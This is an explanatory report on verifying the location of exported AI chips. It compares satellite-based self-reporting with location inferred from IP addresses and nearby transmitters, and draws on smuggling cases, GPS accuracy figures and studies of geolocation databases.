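# Asset-reported and topology-based geolocation for verifying where AI chips are located

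## What does it mean to verify where an AI chip is, and what are the two kinds of method?

Chip location verification is the practice of confirming where an advanced AI chip is after its sale. These chips are processors such as Nvidia's H100, which companies install in servers, often by the thousand, to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the restrictions. BIS can refuse a licence for a shipment to Shanghai, but it is much harder to learn whether a server lawfully shipped to Kuala Lumpur is still there a year later.

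Two kinds of method might help verify where an AI chip is. In asset-reported geolocation, the chip works out its own position, usually from satellites, and reports it. In topology-based geolocation, someone infers the position from the networks and radio transmitters around the chip. Both are alternatives to delay-based geolocation, which times a chip's replies to a server at a known location to calculate the maximum distance between them. The comparison matters to legislators because the Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location verification for exported advanced chips.

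*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines the goal of verification as assuring the verifier that a chip's reported location is genuine and that nobody has manipulated it. This requires more than finding a location, because the holder of a smuggled chip has a strong reason to tamper with the result, unlike a driver using a phone for directions. The verifier is whoever needs convincing, such as a regulator, an exporter or an auditor. The operator is whoever physically controls the chip, lawfully or not. Spoofing means making a device appear to be somewhere it is not.

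### How chips leave their authorised destinations

A chip can change hands several times before anyone switches it on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells some chips directly, while others reach customers through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, or through a few large distributors who supply many small, scattered resellers. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". But Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Tracing chips through foreign companies requires access to their records and sometimes to their buildings, so the regulator usually knows little about where a chip goes after the first sale.

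Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the same think tank, described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, somebody relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

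The most detailed public estimate of the total is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI. In it, Isabel Juniewicz put the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same capacity). The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Juniewicz counted chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and separately estimated sales on the Chinese grey market. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so the model uses detection rates from 10% to 80%. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of them.

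Customs records also support the smuggling estimate, though they don't prove it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as different rules for recording where a shipment came from.

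A recent smuggling case shows the kind of deception a verifier may face. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. At least $510 million worth reached China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to the indictment, which is summarised in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. To satisfy auditors, the men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to peel off and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remain allegations.

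In a smaller case, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, of sending more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China while telling manufacturers that the users were in places like Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 servers with H100 chips. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but soon afterwards an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

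It is unclear where some of the chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, are located. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person in June 2025. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that it was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but it did not announce charges. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

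Sellers and regulators rely largely on documents and visits to check where chips are. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia has buyers of its high-end servers certify where and how they use the machines and accept inspections, but that local salespeople with an interest in the next sale often do the inspecting. A check based on evidence from the chip itself would at least not depend on a sticker attached to the hardware.

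### Three tasks, and the precision each needs

"Where is this chip?" can stand for three different jobs, and a method may be good enough for one and useless for another.

Often a verifier only needs to know that a chip is not in a banned country. It would not have mattered whether Lui's 27 servers were in Kuala Lumpur or Penang, as long as they were not in China. Showing that a chip is in a stated place is more demanding, because the verifier needs a claim to test, such as a warehouse address, and evidence that distinguishes that place from the alternatives that matter. Finding a chip with no prior claim about its location is hardest, and a verifier would have to do this for Megaspeed's unaccounted-for processors.

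Knowing which country a chip is in is usually enough to rule out a banned country, but the country is harder to determine near borders. IAPS illustrates this with three pairs of cities: Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia (about 100 km apart), Singapore and Kuala Lumpur (about 300 km), and Qingdao in China and Seoul in South Korea (about 600 km).

These distances determine how accurate a method must be. If a method can be wrong by up to *r* kilometres, the verifier knows only that the chip is somewhere within *r* of the estimate. Suppose an honest operator's chip is *d* kilometres from the banned territory. The estimate may err by the full *r* towards that territory, which leaves a gap of *d* − *r*. The verifier can rule the territory out only if this gap is larger than *r*, so a guarantee requires *r* < *d*/2. To rule out Kaliningrad for a chip in Gdansk, the error must stay under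 about 50 km. To rule out Qingdao for a chip in Seoul, an error of 300 km is small enough. The real limits are a little stricter, because a ban begins at the border and not in the city. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so even a very coarse method is precise enough for the most common smuggling route.

If *r* is a true upper limit on the error, a chip inside the banned territory can never pass, because the circle of radius *r* around its estimated location always includes its true location. A coarser method has a larger *r*, so the verifier cannot clear as many legitimately located chips near borders. A diverted chip can pass only if its operator can push the error beyond *r*, and preventing that depends on the method's security, not its precision.

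When a chip's location has been stated, the precision needed to check it depends on how specific the statement is. The test above is enough for a licence that names a country, but a licence that names a data centre needs a method that can distinguish that building from the next industrial estate. When no location has been stated, the error determines the size of the area to search. An uncertainty of 5 km leaves about 80 square kilometres, and 100 km leaves more than 31,000. IAPS judges that detecting large clusters of chips, one use for such a search, becomes impractical once the uncertainty exceeds several kilometres.

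The borders that matter can change suddenly. When Lui's servers left California, exporters didn't need a licence to send them to Malaysia or Singapore. Since 19 November 2026 they have needed one for both countries, and for Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is part of a US-headquartered group. BIS cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a chip licensed for Singapore turns up in Kuala Lumpur, that alone may now be a violation, so a verifier might have to tell apart two cities 300 km from each other.

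The same rule also restricts data centres anywhere in the world from providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, and it can apply to chips already installed abroad, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). No location method can show whether a data centre is complying with this restriction, because a company in Beijing can rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays where it is supposed to be.

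### Knowing which chip is answering

A location report is of little use unless it comes from the right chip. The replica servers carried convincing serial numbers, and an inspector on site could not easily have told them from the real ones. Attestation uses cryptography to address this problem. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip. The verifier sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature against the matching public key. Because the number is new each time, an old reply cannot be reused. The signed reply can also identify the firmware the chip is running.

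A replica lacks this key, so it cannot produce the signature. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors screen chips by serial number and confirm their identity by attestation while the chips are powered on. Attestation proves a chip's identity but not its location. If somebody feeds a chip false satellite signals, it will sign the false position, and the signature will still be valid.

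It also needs electricity and a network connection. A chip in a shipping container or a warehouse cannot respond, so the only sign of a diversion between the port and the data centre is that the chip never starts to report. Regulators could treat this silence as a reason to investigate, and IAPS lists it as suspicious, along with impossible positions such as the middle of the Pacific. However, a chip also fails to report if it is in storage because its data centre is delayed.

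A verifier can notice that a chip is not reporting only if it knows the chip exists. A chip registry provides this knowledge by linking each chip's identifier to its owner and authorised location. Mobile networks do something similar when they compare a phone's identification number with a list of stolen handsets. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry covering both US exports and re-exports from third countries, though they concede that some resellers and foreign governments may not cooperate. Without those entries, the registry would be weakest where diversion happens. Without any registry, the verifier learns very little from a correctly attested chip in Johor, since nobody can say whether it is authorised to be there.

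### Three classes of operator

The security a method needs depends on who is trying to defeat it. IAPS borrows three classes of operator from an earlier report by Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Minimally adversarial operators, such as a US technology company, spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid discovery. Covertly adversarial operators, such as a shell company, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial operators, such as a hostile state or its intelligence service, have large resources and do not mind if the verifier finds out.

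Most of the alleged smuggling fits the covert class, since people who stage thousands of dummy servers are spending real money to avoid notice. But each class combines a level of resources with a level of fear of discovery, and the two can change separately as a chip moves. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so a small firm in Shenzhen that buys a diverted server may have a modest budget and little reason to hide. The threat of getting caught deters the intermediary in Malaysia much more than the final buyer. A method that relies on deterrence therefore has to produce its evidence while someone who fears the consequences still holds the chip.

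### The three families of method

The names of the methods come from Brass and Aarne's classification, which they adapted from research on locating data in the cloud.

In asset-reported geolocation, the device computes its own position from outside signals and sends the result to a verifier. The signals usually come from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo.

Topology-based geolocation means inferring a device's position from its network address or from nearby transmitters whose locations are known. For example, a mobile phone can be located from the cell towers in its range.

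In delay-based geolocation, trusted servers called landmarks, whose locations are known, exchange signed messages with the chip and measure the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the landmark.

The middle term is confusing because it covers two quite different procedures. IAPS defines it in one place by radio emitters such as cell towers and wifi routers, and in another by "digital characteristics" that include an internet address. It then lists an antenna as a typical requirement, but only the radio version needs one, because the chip has to pick up the transmitters around it. In IP geolocation, the verifier takes the internet address that a reply came from and looks it up in a database linking addresses to places, which requires no new hardware on the chip. The radio version can fail if the antenna can't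 pick up signals inside a data centre, while IP geolocation can fail if the address doesn't belong to the place where the chip is.

Researchers who measure the internet use "topology-based" in another sense, for methods that combine delay measurements with a map of the routes traffic takes between networks. Knowing where one router is then helps locate the next. A computer scientist and an export-control lawyer may therefore mean different systems by "topology-based geolocation".

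Here, "topology-based" has the same meaning as in the chip literature and covers both address lookups and readings of nearby transmitters. The specific procedure is named where the difference matters. A method in which a chip calculates its own position from wifi routers is still topology-based, because the evidence comes from transmitters on the ground. A method that infers location from the timing of messages is delay-based, even if it also uses a map of the network.

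## How does a chip find and report its own position, and how exact is the result?

Asset-reported geolocation usually relies on GNSS satellites, such as those of GPS, which orbit about 20,200 km above the ground. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and details of its orbit. A receiver measures how long the signals took to arrive, converts those times into distances, and calculates the position that matches them.

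### From timed signals to a position

The signal contains a fixed pattern of 1,023 pulses, which repeats every millisecond. The receiver generates the same pattern and shifts its copy until the two line up, which shows when the signal arrived. It then subtracts the time at which the satellite sent the signal and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. A timing error of one microsecond makes this distance wrong by about 300 m.

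With a perfect clock, a receiver would need only three satellites. Each distance puts it somewhere on a sphere around that satellite, and three spheres meet at just two points, one of them far from the Earth's surface. But most receivers have cheap quartz clocks, which drift. If the clock is fast by *b* seconds, every signal seems to have travelled for *b* seconds too long, and every distance comes out too large by the same amount, *cb*, where *c* is the speed of light. The receiver therefore treats *b* as a fourth unknown, alongside its coordinates *x*, *y* and *z*, and needs a fourth satellite to solve for it. If satellite *i* is at (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *zᵢ*), the measured distance *ρᵢ* is

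*ρᵢ* = √[(*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)² + (*z* − *zᵢ*)²] + *cb*

Four satellites give four such equations. The square roots make them awkward to solve directly, so the receiver starts from a guess, such as its last known position, and improves it. It calculates the distances it would measure if the guess were right and subtracts them from the real measurements. The differences, Δ*ρᵢ*, show how to correct the guess:

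Δ*ρᵢ* = −*uᵢ*Δ*x* − *vᵢ*Δ*y* − *wᵢ*Δ*z* + *c*Δ*b*

Here (*uᵢ*, *vᵢ*, *wᵢ*) is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the guess towards the satellite. These equations are linear, so the receiver can solve them directly, move the guess and repeat. A few rounds are usually enough.

Suppose one satellite is directly overhead and three others are 30° above the horizon, evenly spaced around the compass, with one due north. If the receiver's clock is one microsecond fast, all four measured distances are 300 m too long. The solution is *cb* = 300 m with no change in position.

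Now suppose the clock is right, but the signal from the northern satellite bounces off a building and arrives one microsecond late. Only that distance is 300 m too long. Writing *n* for the resulting error northwards and *h* for the error upwards (the east–west error is zero by symmetry), the equations are:

- Overhead satellite: −*h* + *cb* = 0
- Northern satellite: −0.866*n* − 0.5*h* + *cb* = 300
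- Each of the other two: 0.433*n* − 0.5*h* + *cb* = 0

The solution is *n* = −231, *h* = 200 and *cb* = 200, so the calculated position is 231 m too far south and 200 m too high. An error in a single signal moves the position, unlike an error shared by all the signals, which changes only the clock term *cb*.

How far a distance error shifts the calculated position depends on where the satellites are. If they are crowded into one part of the sky, small errors in distance become large errors in position. Engineers call this magnification dilution of precision, and in the example it is about 2.7 in three dimensions. The official GPS standard requires a value of 6 or less at least 98% of the time worldwide. The US Federal Aviation Administration's quarterly *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025) gives a value below 3 for 99.9% of the time between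 July and September 2025. Receivers under an open sky usually pick up more than four satellites. A fifth lets the receiver detect that one measurement disagrees with the rest, and a sixth lets it work out which one.

### Accuracy under an open sky

The GPS standard requires 95% of horizontal errors to be within 8 m on average across the world, and within 15 m at the worst site. Actual performance is usually better. At the FAA's reference stations, which are mostly in North America, the 95% error ranged from 1.64 m in Minneapolis to 7.93 m in Honolulu. Even in Honolulu, 99.99% of the errors were below 18 m.

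The engineering company GMV monitors GPS for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. Its *Global Positioning System (GPS) Performance* (2026) gives a more recent figure, a 95% horizontal error of less than 5 m between April and June 2026, measured mostly in Nottingham. In the year to June, thirteen unplanned outages took satellites in the main constellation out of service for a total of 490 hours, but at least 29 healthy satellites were always broadcasting. Brief gaps would matter even less to a verifier than to a pilot, because a chip can report an hour later.

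Individual satellites in Galileo, the European system, contributed between 0.27 and 1.02 m of error to the measured distance for receivers using one frequency, and between 0.15 and 0.57 m for those using two, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Performance Reports for Q1 2026 are now available!* (2026). These figures aren't comparable with the GPS position errors, which also include the effects of the atmosphere, reflections and satellite geometry.

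All these measurements are close to the best case. IAPS gives a wider range for GPS, from about 3 m to about 100 m in most cases. The official figures are at the low end because reference antennas are fixed and have a clear view of the sky. The official web page *GPS Accuracy* explains that the US government's commitments cover only the signals transmitted in space, not the receiver. Reflections alone could account for the high end. In the example above, if a reflection lengthened the northern signal's path by 100 m, the calculated position would move 77 m south.

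Even an error of 100 m is 500 times smaller than the 50 km needed to distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad, and it is usually small enough to distinguish one data centre from another. Some errors will exceed a 95% figure, but a verifier could allow a margin of a kilometre and still rule out a banned country almost everywhere. If an honest chip can receive the signals, its position will be exact enough for nearly any export licence.

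### What walls, racks and interference do to the signal

GPS signals are difficult to receive indoors because they are so weak. The US government designed GPS to deliver at least −128.5 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) at the ground, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Each 10 dB is a factor of ten, so a loss of 20 dB leaves a hundredth of the power.

The signal is weaker than the receiver's own background noise even outdoors. An ideal receiver has about −111 dBm of random electrical noise across the signal's 2 MHz band, more than 50 times the power of the signal. The receiver can still find the signal because it has a copy of the pattern. Adding up a full millisecond of matching pulses raises the signal to about 15 dB above the noise.

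Walls quickly use up this margin. At GPS frequencies, wood or plain glass typically weakens the signal by a few decibels, brick by perhaps 5 to 15 dB, and concrete by 10 to 30 dB or more, depending on its thickness and reinforcement. Sheet metal blocks almost everything except what leaks through gaps. If a concrete roof weakens the signal by 20 dB and the metal of the rack and server case weakens it by another 20 dB, only a ten-thousandth of the outdoor power is left, about −168.5 dBm. The most sensitive commercial receivers can track a signal they have already found down to around −165 dBm, but the signal must be much stronger for them to find it initially.

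Unlike a phone in a basement, a chip in a data centre stays still and can download the satellites' orbits over its network connection instead of decoding them from the signal, so it could add up the pattern for much longer. But to make up for a 40 dB loss, the receiver would have to add up 10 seconds of signal instead of one millisecond, and its clock would have to stay in step with the radio wave throughout. This requires a stability of a few parts in a hundred billion, which cheap quartz clocks can't provide.

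Servers make the problem worse because their power supplies and high-speed circuits emit radio noise. If they raise the noise tenfold, reception suffers as much as it would from another 10 dB of signal loss through the walls. The signals that do get in have often bounced off metal, so even if the receiver can calculate a position, it may be wrong by a hundred metres or more.

The common claim that GPS doesn't work in data centres is sound for an antenna next to the chip, but the antenna can be elsewhere, and many data centres already have one on the roof. IAPS considers it unlikely that AI chips could receive the signals consistently among so much metal and interference. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, satellite signals often can't get through data-centre walls. A draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body,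 is mainly about how to express a location in an attestation, but it gives the example of a metal enclosure, or Faraday cage, that the signals don't reach (IETF, 2026).

### The antenna on the roof

Data centres use GPS antennas to set their clocks. When thousands of machines share a database, they need a common time to determine which change came first, and GPS provides a very accurate one. In the system Meta (2022) described, an antenna with a clear view of the sky feeds a receiver, a device called a time appliance turns the signal into a reference clock, and the network distributes the time to the servers. One appliance can serve up to a million machines.

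Other large cloud companies have similar systems. Amazon has satellite-connected and atomic reference clocks in each of its cloud regions, according to AWS's *Precision clock and time synchronization on your EC2 instance*. AWS announced in *Amazon Time Sync Service supports Microsecond-Accurate Time in Malaysia and Ohio Regions* (2024) that customers in its Malaysia region could use local clocks set by GPS. Malaysia is a common stop on the alleged smuggling routes. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe time servers in each Google data centre, some with a GPS receiver and its own antenna and others with an atomic clock. An answer on a Microsoft forum, Microsoft Learn's *Time synchronization responsibility for Azure PaaS*, also mentions GPS-backed clocks but doesn't specify where the antennas are.

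A building full of AI chips does not necessarily have an antenna, because a smaller operator can get accurate time over a network. Equinix, a data-centre company, sells a service that takes time from GNSS receivers at selected sites and distributes it to customers elsewhere. According to Equinix, its North American customers, including those in Mexico, receive time from New York, Silicon Valley or Toronto, and customers in much of the Asia-Pacific region receive it from Hong Kong or Tokyo. A server's clock can therefore be set by GPS through an antenna in another country.

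Where a roof antenna exists, the receiver already calculates a position, because it needs one to work out the time accurately. Meta notes that a receiver typically needs to fix its position to within 10 m before it can enter its most precise timing mode. A regulator might hope to use this position as the location of the chips in the building below.

A satellite receiver calculates the position of its antenna, however long the cable between them is. Meta tested a system that carries satellite signals over optical fibre, which can run for several kilometres without amplifiers and delays the signal by about 4.9 nanoseconds per metre. Five kilometres of fibre would therefore add 24.5 microseconds to every signal's travel time, or about 7,300 m to every measured distance. Because the delay is the same for every satellite, the receiver's calculation treats it as clock error, like the fast clock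 in the example. The receiver still calculates the antenna's position on the roof, and the coordinates are the same whether the receiver is one floor down or 5 km away.

The gap between the receiver and the AI chip is another problem, because the messages that synchronise a server's clock carry the time but not a position. Timing those messages could limit how far apart the two are. In logs that Meta published, the one-way delay between a server and its time source was about 4.1 microseconds, enough for at most 840 m of fibre. But the calculation relies on every network switch, all controlled by the operator, to report how long it held each message. When one switch's correction was missing, the estimated delay jumped to 168 microseconds, equivalent to about 34 km of fibre. A verifier that relies on message timing to connect the chip to the antenna is also using a delay-based method, over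 a short distance.

### What a chip or server would need

A self-reporting system needs more than a GPS receiver:

1. A receiver, which could be on the chip, elsewhere in the server or in a separate box that serves the whole building.
2. An antenna with a clear view of the sky.
3. Cabling between the antenna and the receiver, with splitters if several receivers share the antenna.
4. A secret key in the receiver as well as in the chip, so that both can sign the report.
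5. A channel to the verifier, such as an ordinary internet connection.

Putting the receiver on the chip would link the reported position most closely to the processor, but chip designers have little space to spare. IAPS notes that they would probably prefer not to add hardware, and that multi-antenna receivers, which are harder to spoof, are unlikely to fit. Putting the receiver elsewhere in the server avoids the space problem. Meta's *Open sourcing a more precise time appliance* (2021) describes a plug-in card with a GNSS receiver, an atomic clock and programmable logic. A card for reporting location could be simpler, since it wouldn't need an atomic clock.

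The cabling may be a greater burden than the electronics. Ordinary coaxial cable loses 0.2 to 0.3 dB per metre, according to HUBER+SUHNER's *Revolutionising GNSS connectivity for hyperscale data centers*. A 100 m run would weaken the signal by 20 to 30 dB, as much as a thick concrete wall would, unless amplifiers made up the loss. Optical fibre loses at most 0.3 dB per kilometre. HUBER+SUHNER sells fibre systems and reports that one customer cut installation from two or three days to half a day per data hall, with each antenna feeding up to 16 endpoints. At that ratio, a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, eight to a server, would need 1,250 receivers and 79 antennas to give every server its own satellite feed. A single receiver for the whole building would be far cheaper but would provide much less evidence of where any particular chip is.

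The report could extend ordinary attestation. The chip would pass the verifier's unpredictable number to the receiver, which would sign it along with the receiver's position and the time. The chip would then add its own signature, and the verifier would check both. Without a key in the receiver, the chip's signature would prove only that somebody had given it coordinates. The receiver could also include the measured distance to each satellite, letting the verifier repeat the calculation and look for inconsistencies. The IETF draft proposes standard fields for an assessed location but doesn't endorse any way of obtaining it.

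Existing timing receivers could save an operator the cost of an antenna and some cabling, but the receivers would still need keys that the verifier trusts and a secure link to each AI chip.

### Stronger satellite signals

Satellites in lower orbits could reduce the need for a roof antenna. Iridium's communications satellites fly at about 780 km, roughly 26 times closer than GPS satellites when directly overhead. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so the same transmitter would deliver about 670 times as much power, a gain of 28 dB. In the earlier example, where a concrete roof and a metal rack weaken the signal by 40 dB, this gain would leave it 12 dB weaker than GPS outdoors, which an ordinary receiver can often handle. The real gain depends on the transmitters and on how each satellite directs its power.

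Iridium's *Data Centers* already advertises such a service, offering accurate timing from an indoor antenna with no cable to the roof. This is a vendor's claim, and an antenna that works indoors may not work inside a closed metal rack.

Timing is also easier than positioning. A receiver whose position is already known has only its clock error to solve for, so one satellite is enough. Iridium has 66 active satellites, spread most thinly near the equator, so a receiver in Malaysia or Singapore will often have only one or two in view. To find its position, it would have to collect measurements over several minutes as the satellites moved across the sky. That would be too slow for a car but fine for a server, and an error of a few hundred metres would be acceptable for most licences.

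A low-orbit receiver would need the same keys, signed report and channel to the verifier as a GPS receiver. Its main advantage is that the antenna could be in or beside the server, which would shorten the unverified link between the antenna and the chip. If it also made roof cabling unnecessary, it could suit operators who rent space and can't install anything on the roof.

### Indoor beacons

Beacons inside the building avoid relying on weak satellite signals. They are a topology-based method, but they could cover the distance between a roof antenna and a chip. Ultra-wideband radios send pulses lasting a few billionths of a second. A device can time these pulses to measure its distance from a beacon, typically to within 10 to 30 cm over a few tens of metres, though metal racks reflect the pulses and block some paths. Radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in electronic passports,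 usually shows only that a tag is within range of a reader. IAPS puts the range of RFID and similar short-range systems at between about 1 cm and 100 m.

Beacons locate a chip very precisely, but only relative to the beacon, so somebody has to establish where the beacon is and make sure it stays there. If an operator moved the racks and beacons together from Johor to Shenzhen, every measured distance could remain the same. Each server would also need a compatible radio or tag, and somebody would have to install the beacons before the chips arrived. IAPS concludes that these systems aren't useful for chip verification without universal agreement to use them and a secure way for the beacons to prove their identity. A sealed beacon with its own key and a feed from a roof antenna would be more convincing, but it would also require all the satellite equipment.

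The chips' neighbours could also act as beacons. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an interviewee describes systems that regularly check whether the machines around them are still present. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid failing the check. The method shows that the machines are together but not where they are, so it needs at least one machine whose location the verifier has confirmed by other means. It also helps little when an intermediary ships servers onward before they are installed, because no neighbouring machines are checking for them yet.

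## How is a chip located from the networks around it, and how exact is the result?

Looking up a server's internet address is the easiest form of topology-based geolocation, because any server that answers a verifier over the internet reveals an address. The other forms need a radio that can pick up Wi-Fi access points or mobile phone masts.

IAPS estimates that network-based methods are accurate to about 50 to 500 m in good conditions. Its text applies this figure to mobile networks tracking phones in cities, but a summary table also lists it for internet addresses and Wi-Fi. The figure is reasonable for urban phone masts, but Wi-Fi is often more accurate and internet addresses are usually far less accurate.

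### From an internet address to a place

Unlike a phone number, an internet address has no digits that indicate a country. Five regional registries give out blocks of consecutive addresses to network operators, hosting companies and other organisations, which often pass them on to customers. Each registry publishes the holder and a country code for each block. *Where are you?*, from the Asia-Pacific registry's research arm, APNIC Labs, explains that this code gives the country of the holder's head office. Most network operators work in a single country, so the code usually matches where the addresses are used. But a holder can use its addresses abroad, and the registry may never find out.

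A verifier would normally consult a commercial database. MaxMind, which sells one, starts from the registry's country code and refines it with evidence such as location lists that network operators publish, the known location of the network that carries the block's traffic, router names (which often contain airport codes), and the time that test messages take to reach the addresses. A set of rules then resolves conflicts and produces one location. The customer sees only the finished entry, not the timing data or other evidence behind it.

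Each entry in a geolocation database covers a range of IP addresses, so every machine in the range gets the same location. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) examined ranges where they knew the positions of at least two devices. Depending on the database, 32% to 40% of these ranges contained devices more than 100 km apart, so no single location could be close to all of them.

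### Operators' own location lists

The lists that network operators publish, called geofeeds, are text files with one line for each block of addresses. *A Format for Self-Published IP Geolocation Feeds* (Kline, Duleba and colleagues, 2020) sets out the format. A line such as "203.0.113.0/24, MY, MY-01, Johor Bahru" places 256 addresses in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru.

An operator should know where its equipment is, but it may not keep its geofeed up to date. Gasser and Beverly (2026), in *Geoflaw*, tried to download every geofeed listed in the registries each week from August to November 2026. By 4 November they had found more than 5,000. These covered nearly 335 million addresses in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, or about 8% of all possible IPv4 addresses. Each week, 12% to 20% of the links to the files failed, and about one in five of the downloaded files broke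 the format's rules.

When two geofeeds listed the same block, they seldom disagreed. Of 281,000 shared blocks, about 3,800 had a real conflict, including 1,200 over the country. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because two pairs of geofeeds, each pair from a single company, account for almost nine-tenths of the overlap. Some conflicts would matter to an export-control officer. For one block of 256 addresses, one geofeed gave Singapore and another gave Sydney. A damaged line in the second geofeed, apparently for the same block, gave Hong Kong.

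The holder of a block of IP addresses can sign its geofeed cryptographically, but Gasser and Beverly found no signed geofeeds. A signature would show who published an entry and that nobody had altered it but, as APNIC Labs points out, not that the location was true.

### How often the databases are right

The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term design, held a workshop on IP geolocation in December 2025. Participants estimated that geofeeds give the right country more than 95% of the time but are much less accurate for cities (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation*). This was an informed guess. Three groups of researchers have since published measurements of the commercial geolocation databases.

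The most encouraging results come from Nabi and colleagues, who compared four databases with 37,302 known positions in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, where one range of addresses often serves customers across a large region. In Asia, 53% to 61% of the entries were more than 100 km from the true position, though nearly always in the right country.

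These positions belonged to schools and to small measuring devices that volunteers plug in, mostly on ordinary internet connections. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) tested something closer to an AI data centre: "looking glasses", the public servers that networks and hosting companies run for testing connections. They accepted each server's advertised location unless signal timing ruled it out, which left about 2,750 IPv4 addresses.

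In *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, Marques and Gasser (2026) ran an easier test on roughly a million IPv4 addresses of all kinds. They checked whether the country listed for each address was physically possible, given how quickly the address had replied to devices at known locations. The table shows the results of both studies.

| Database | Test servers in the right country (Leung and Gasser) | Test servers in the right city (Leung and Gasser) | Listed country physically possible (Marques and Gasser) |
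|---|---|---|---|
| IPinfo | 95.7% | 78.3% | 98.7% |
| DB-IP (paid version) | 64.7% | 30.4% | 95.8% |
| MaxMind (paid version) | 58.7% | 16.0% | 93.6% |
| IP2Location | 56.3% | 27.4% | 94.2% |

IPinfo employees wrote both studies, and IPinfo came first in every column. They also used IPinfo's timing network to screen the test servers, but the screening removed only 56 IPv4 addresses, too few to explain a lead of 31 percentage points. A more serious concern is that the locations of looking glasses are public, so a database company could copy them. An AI data centre may not publish which addresses it uses, so IPinfo's score there could be lower.

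The last column is an upper limit on accuracy, because a listed country that passes the timing test may still be wrong. One that fails is wrong, provided the measuring device is where its owner says it is. For addresses in the newer IPv6 system, only 81% to 89% of the listed countries were possible.

The results for test servers and for ordinary connections differ too much for either to be used as the error rate for AI chips. Hosting companies often lease addresses and use them far from the address holder's head office, so the test servers are probably the better guide. If so, among 10,000 servers whose owners had reported their locations truthfully, even the best database would put 430 in the wrong country, and the worst would misplace nearly 4,400. Because each database entry covers a whole range of addresses, the errors would tend to affect entire sites. This would make them easier to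 investigate, since one phone call or visit could clear hundreds of servers.

Consulting several databases is of limited help. Leung and Gasser found that all the databases placed the server within 20 km of its true location in only 16.5% of IPv4 cases, and all were off by more than 20 km in 10%. In the rest, some databases were within 20 km and others were not.

IP geolocation also lacks a reliable upper limit on its error, and a verifier needs such a limit to guarantee that a chip isn't across a border. MaxMind publishes an "accuracy radius" with each location in its free database, but Nabi and colleagues found that the true error exceeded this radius in 51% of cases. In a tenth of cases, the error was at least about ten times the radius.

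### What the address stands for

Even a correct geofeed entry may describe a different location from the one needed. Participants in the 2025 workshop listed four possible meanings of an address's location: where the user is, where the traffic joins the public internet, where the network equipment is, and which country's rules apply. The geofeed format doesn't distinguish between them.

For a data centre, the second meaning causes the most trouble. Servers often have private addresses that work only inside the company's network, and they share a public address at a gateway. If the company runs a private line from servers in Johor to a gateway in Singapore, the verifier sees the gateway's address, and an accurate database will place that address in Singapore.

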